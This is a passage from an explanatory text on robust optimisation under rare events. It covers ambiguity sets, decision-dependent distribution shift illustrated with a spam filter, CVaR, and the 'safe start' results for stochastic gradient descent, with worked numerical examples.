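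Kuhn and colleagues note that researchers have used such sets in robust Markov decision processes. The machine in the earlier example earned 2 per step at the fast speed and 1.2 at the slow speed, where its breakdown rate was known to be 1%. Suppose the planner has seen 3 breakdowns in 100 steps at the fast speed. The 5% criterion allows breakdown rates up to 9.1%, at which running fast is worth 10.98 and running slowly is worth 11.01, so the robust policy runs the machine slowly. After 30 breakdowns in 1,000 steps, the criterion allows rates only up to 4.5%. Running fast is then worth at least 14.2, so the robust policy switches to the fast speed.

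Planners can also choose a radius by *cross-validation*, trying several radii on part of the data and keeping the one whose decisions do best on the rest. This often suits ordinary performance but prepares poorly for rare exceptions, because a radius of zero may look best if the validation data contain no exceptions.

### When the decision changes the distribution

The guarantee assumes that the true distribution stays in the ambiguity set after the planner acts. Suppose a spam filter could use one of two rules. Rule A blocks all text spam but no image spam. Rule B lets through 10% of both kinds. In past data, images made up 1% of spam, and a cautious planner allows for up to 5%. Rule A then lets through at most 5% of spam, so the planner chooses it.

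Once the filter is running, spammers notice that images get through and use them for 60% of their messages, so Rule A now lets through 60% of spam. The calculation was correct for every distribution in the set, but using Rule A led spammers to change the distribution to one outside the set.

One fix is to let the ambiguity set depend on the decision. If the planner allows that Rule A could drive the share of images up to 100%, Rule B is the better choice. But the planner must then forecast how people will react to each rule, and past data may be of little help.

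The same problem arises when an optimiser chooses X. If it always picks X = 0.5, the resulting distribution has a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from the uniform distribution. A ball of radius 0.0001 excludes this distribution, so the figure of 20 does not limit the loss. A ball of radius 0.25 includes it and gives the correct worst case of 1,000. Similarly, a CVaR level that covers the best of 100 draws does not cover the best of 1,000.

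A second assumption is that the planner knows the loss at the exception. If a reward model wrongly gives a harmful reply a high score, minimising CVaR computed from that model's scores gives the planner no reason to avoid the reply. The planner must either measure the true loss or account for the possibility that the score is wrong.

### Why rare losses are hard to train against

Even when the planner knows the loss function, a computer may struggle to minimise a rare loss. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method for large models, estimates the slope of the objective from a small random batch and takes a step downhill. If an exception has a probability of one in 1,000, 77% of batches of 256 do not contain it and so give no information about how to avoid it. In the rest, a loss of 1,000 on the exception raises the batch average to at least 3.9, although the true average is 1.

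In manufacturing, for example, a memory chip contains millions of cells, so each cell must fail extremely rarely. In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) calculate that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% takes a billion ordinary samples. With far fewer, all the samples are likely to be safe, and the estimated slope is almost zero.

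Their remedy includes importance sampling, which reduces the *variance* of the estimate (how much it changes from batch to batch). But a sampling scheme that suits one design may work poorly for another, and nobody knows the best design in advance, so other researchers have adjusted the scheme after every step of the optimisation.

Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, show that this is not always enough. Their simplest example is to find the threshold that a standard normal variable Z exceeds once in 100,000 draws, about 4.26. By the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, this threshold minimises

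t + 100,000 · E[max(Z − t, 0)],

whose slope at t is 1 − 100,000 · P(Z > t).

At t = 0, half of all draws exceed the threshold, so the slope is −49,999. With a step size of 0.0001, the first step overshot to about 5.4. Above the correct threshold the slope is never more than 1, so each step back covers at most 0.0001, and getting within 0.1 of the answer would take more than 10,000 steps. A step size of 0.00001 avoids the overshoot, but progress slows as fewer draws exceed the threshold, and after 2,000 steps t is only about 3.6. Step sizes above 0.0001 overshoot much further.

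If the search starts at t = 10, the slope is almost exactly 1, so a step size of 0.01 covers the distance in about 600 steps. Starting at t = 10 is a *safe start*, an initial decision whose extreme risk is no greater than that of the best decision, up to factors that matter little as the event becomes rarer. A safe start may perform poorly on average. In this example, any threshold of at least 4.26 is a safe start.

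### What a safe start can and cannot do

Lam and Meesena consider objectives of the form "average loss plus a large weight times extreme risk", and describe rarity with a number λ, where the risk at the best decision shrinks roughly like e^(−Iλ) for some positive I. They prove three results for stochastic gradient descent:

- With a safe start and efficient variance reduction, some choice of step size and batch size reaches any desired relative accuracy with high probability, and the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially in λ.
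- Without a safe start, there are problems where the number of samples grows exponentially for every sequence of step sizes that never increases. This happens even when the algorithm knows the slope exactly.
- Without efficient variance reduction, there are problems where a constant step size needs exponentially many samples from some safe starts.

The positive result assumes a convex objective and a risk that changes smoothly with the decision. The two negative results show only that failure can happen in some problems.

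In the threshold example, ordinary gradient descent from t = 10 needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable as the version with variance reduction. Lam and Meesena also divided money between ten assets to minimise CVaR at the 99.999% level. They tried six step sizes, with 100 runs for each. Each run took 500 steps, with 256 simulated returns per step, and they counted it as successful if its CVaR was within 5% of the lowest possible.

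With both a safe start and variance reduction, every run succeeded at a step size of 0.1, and 98% succeeded at a step size of 1. No run succeeded at the other four step sizes, or in any test that lacked a safe start or variance reduction. Without importance sampling, a run's 128,000 simulated returns would contain an average of only 1.3 losses beyond the correct threshold.

These methods need a simulator and some idea of where the large losses occur. A start that is safe against the known failures may not be safe against other failures.

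The evidence from neural networks is weaker. Lam and Meesena trained a small network to tell gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data, heavily penalising answers that changed when random noise was added to the input. They aimed for more than 80% accuracy, with at least 99% of correct answers unchanged by the noise. The unsafe start was an ordinary trained network with 84.5% accuracy, but only 64.6% of its correct answers stayed unchanged. For the safe start, they changed one constant in this network so that it almost always gave the same answer, whatever the input. This lowered accuracy to 66.5% but raised the share of correct answers unchanged by the noise to 99.2%.

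Neither version used variance reduction. Gradient descent met both targets at two of six step sizes from the safe start and at none from the unsafe start, where its best result came close, with 79.5% accuracy and 98.6% survival. Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps, met both targets at three step sizes from the safe start and at two from the unsafe start. Lam and Meesena attribute its success to this rescaling, which dampens the oversized first steps.
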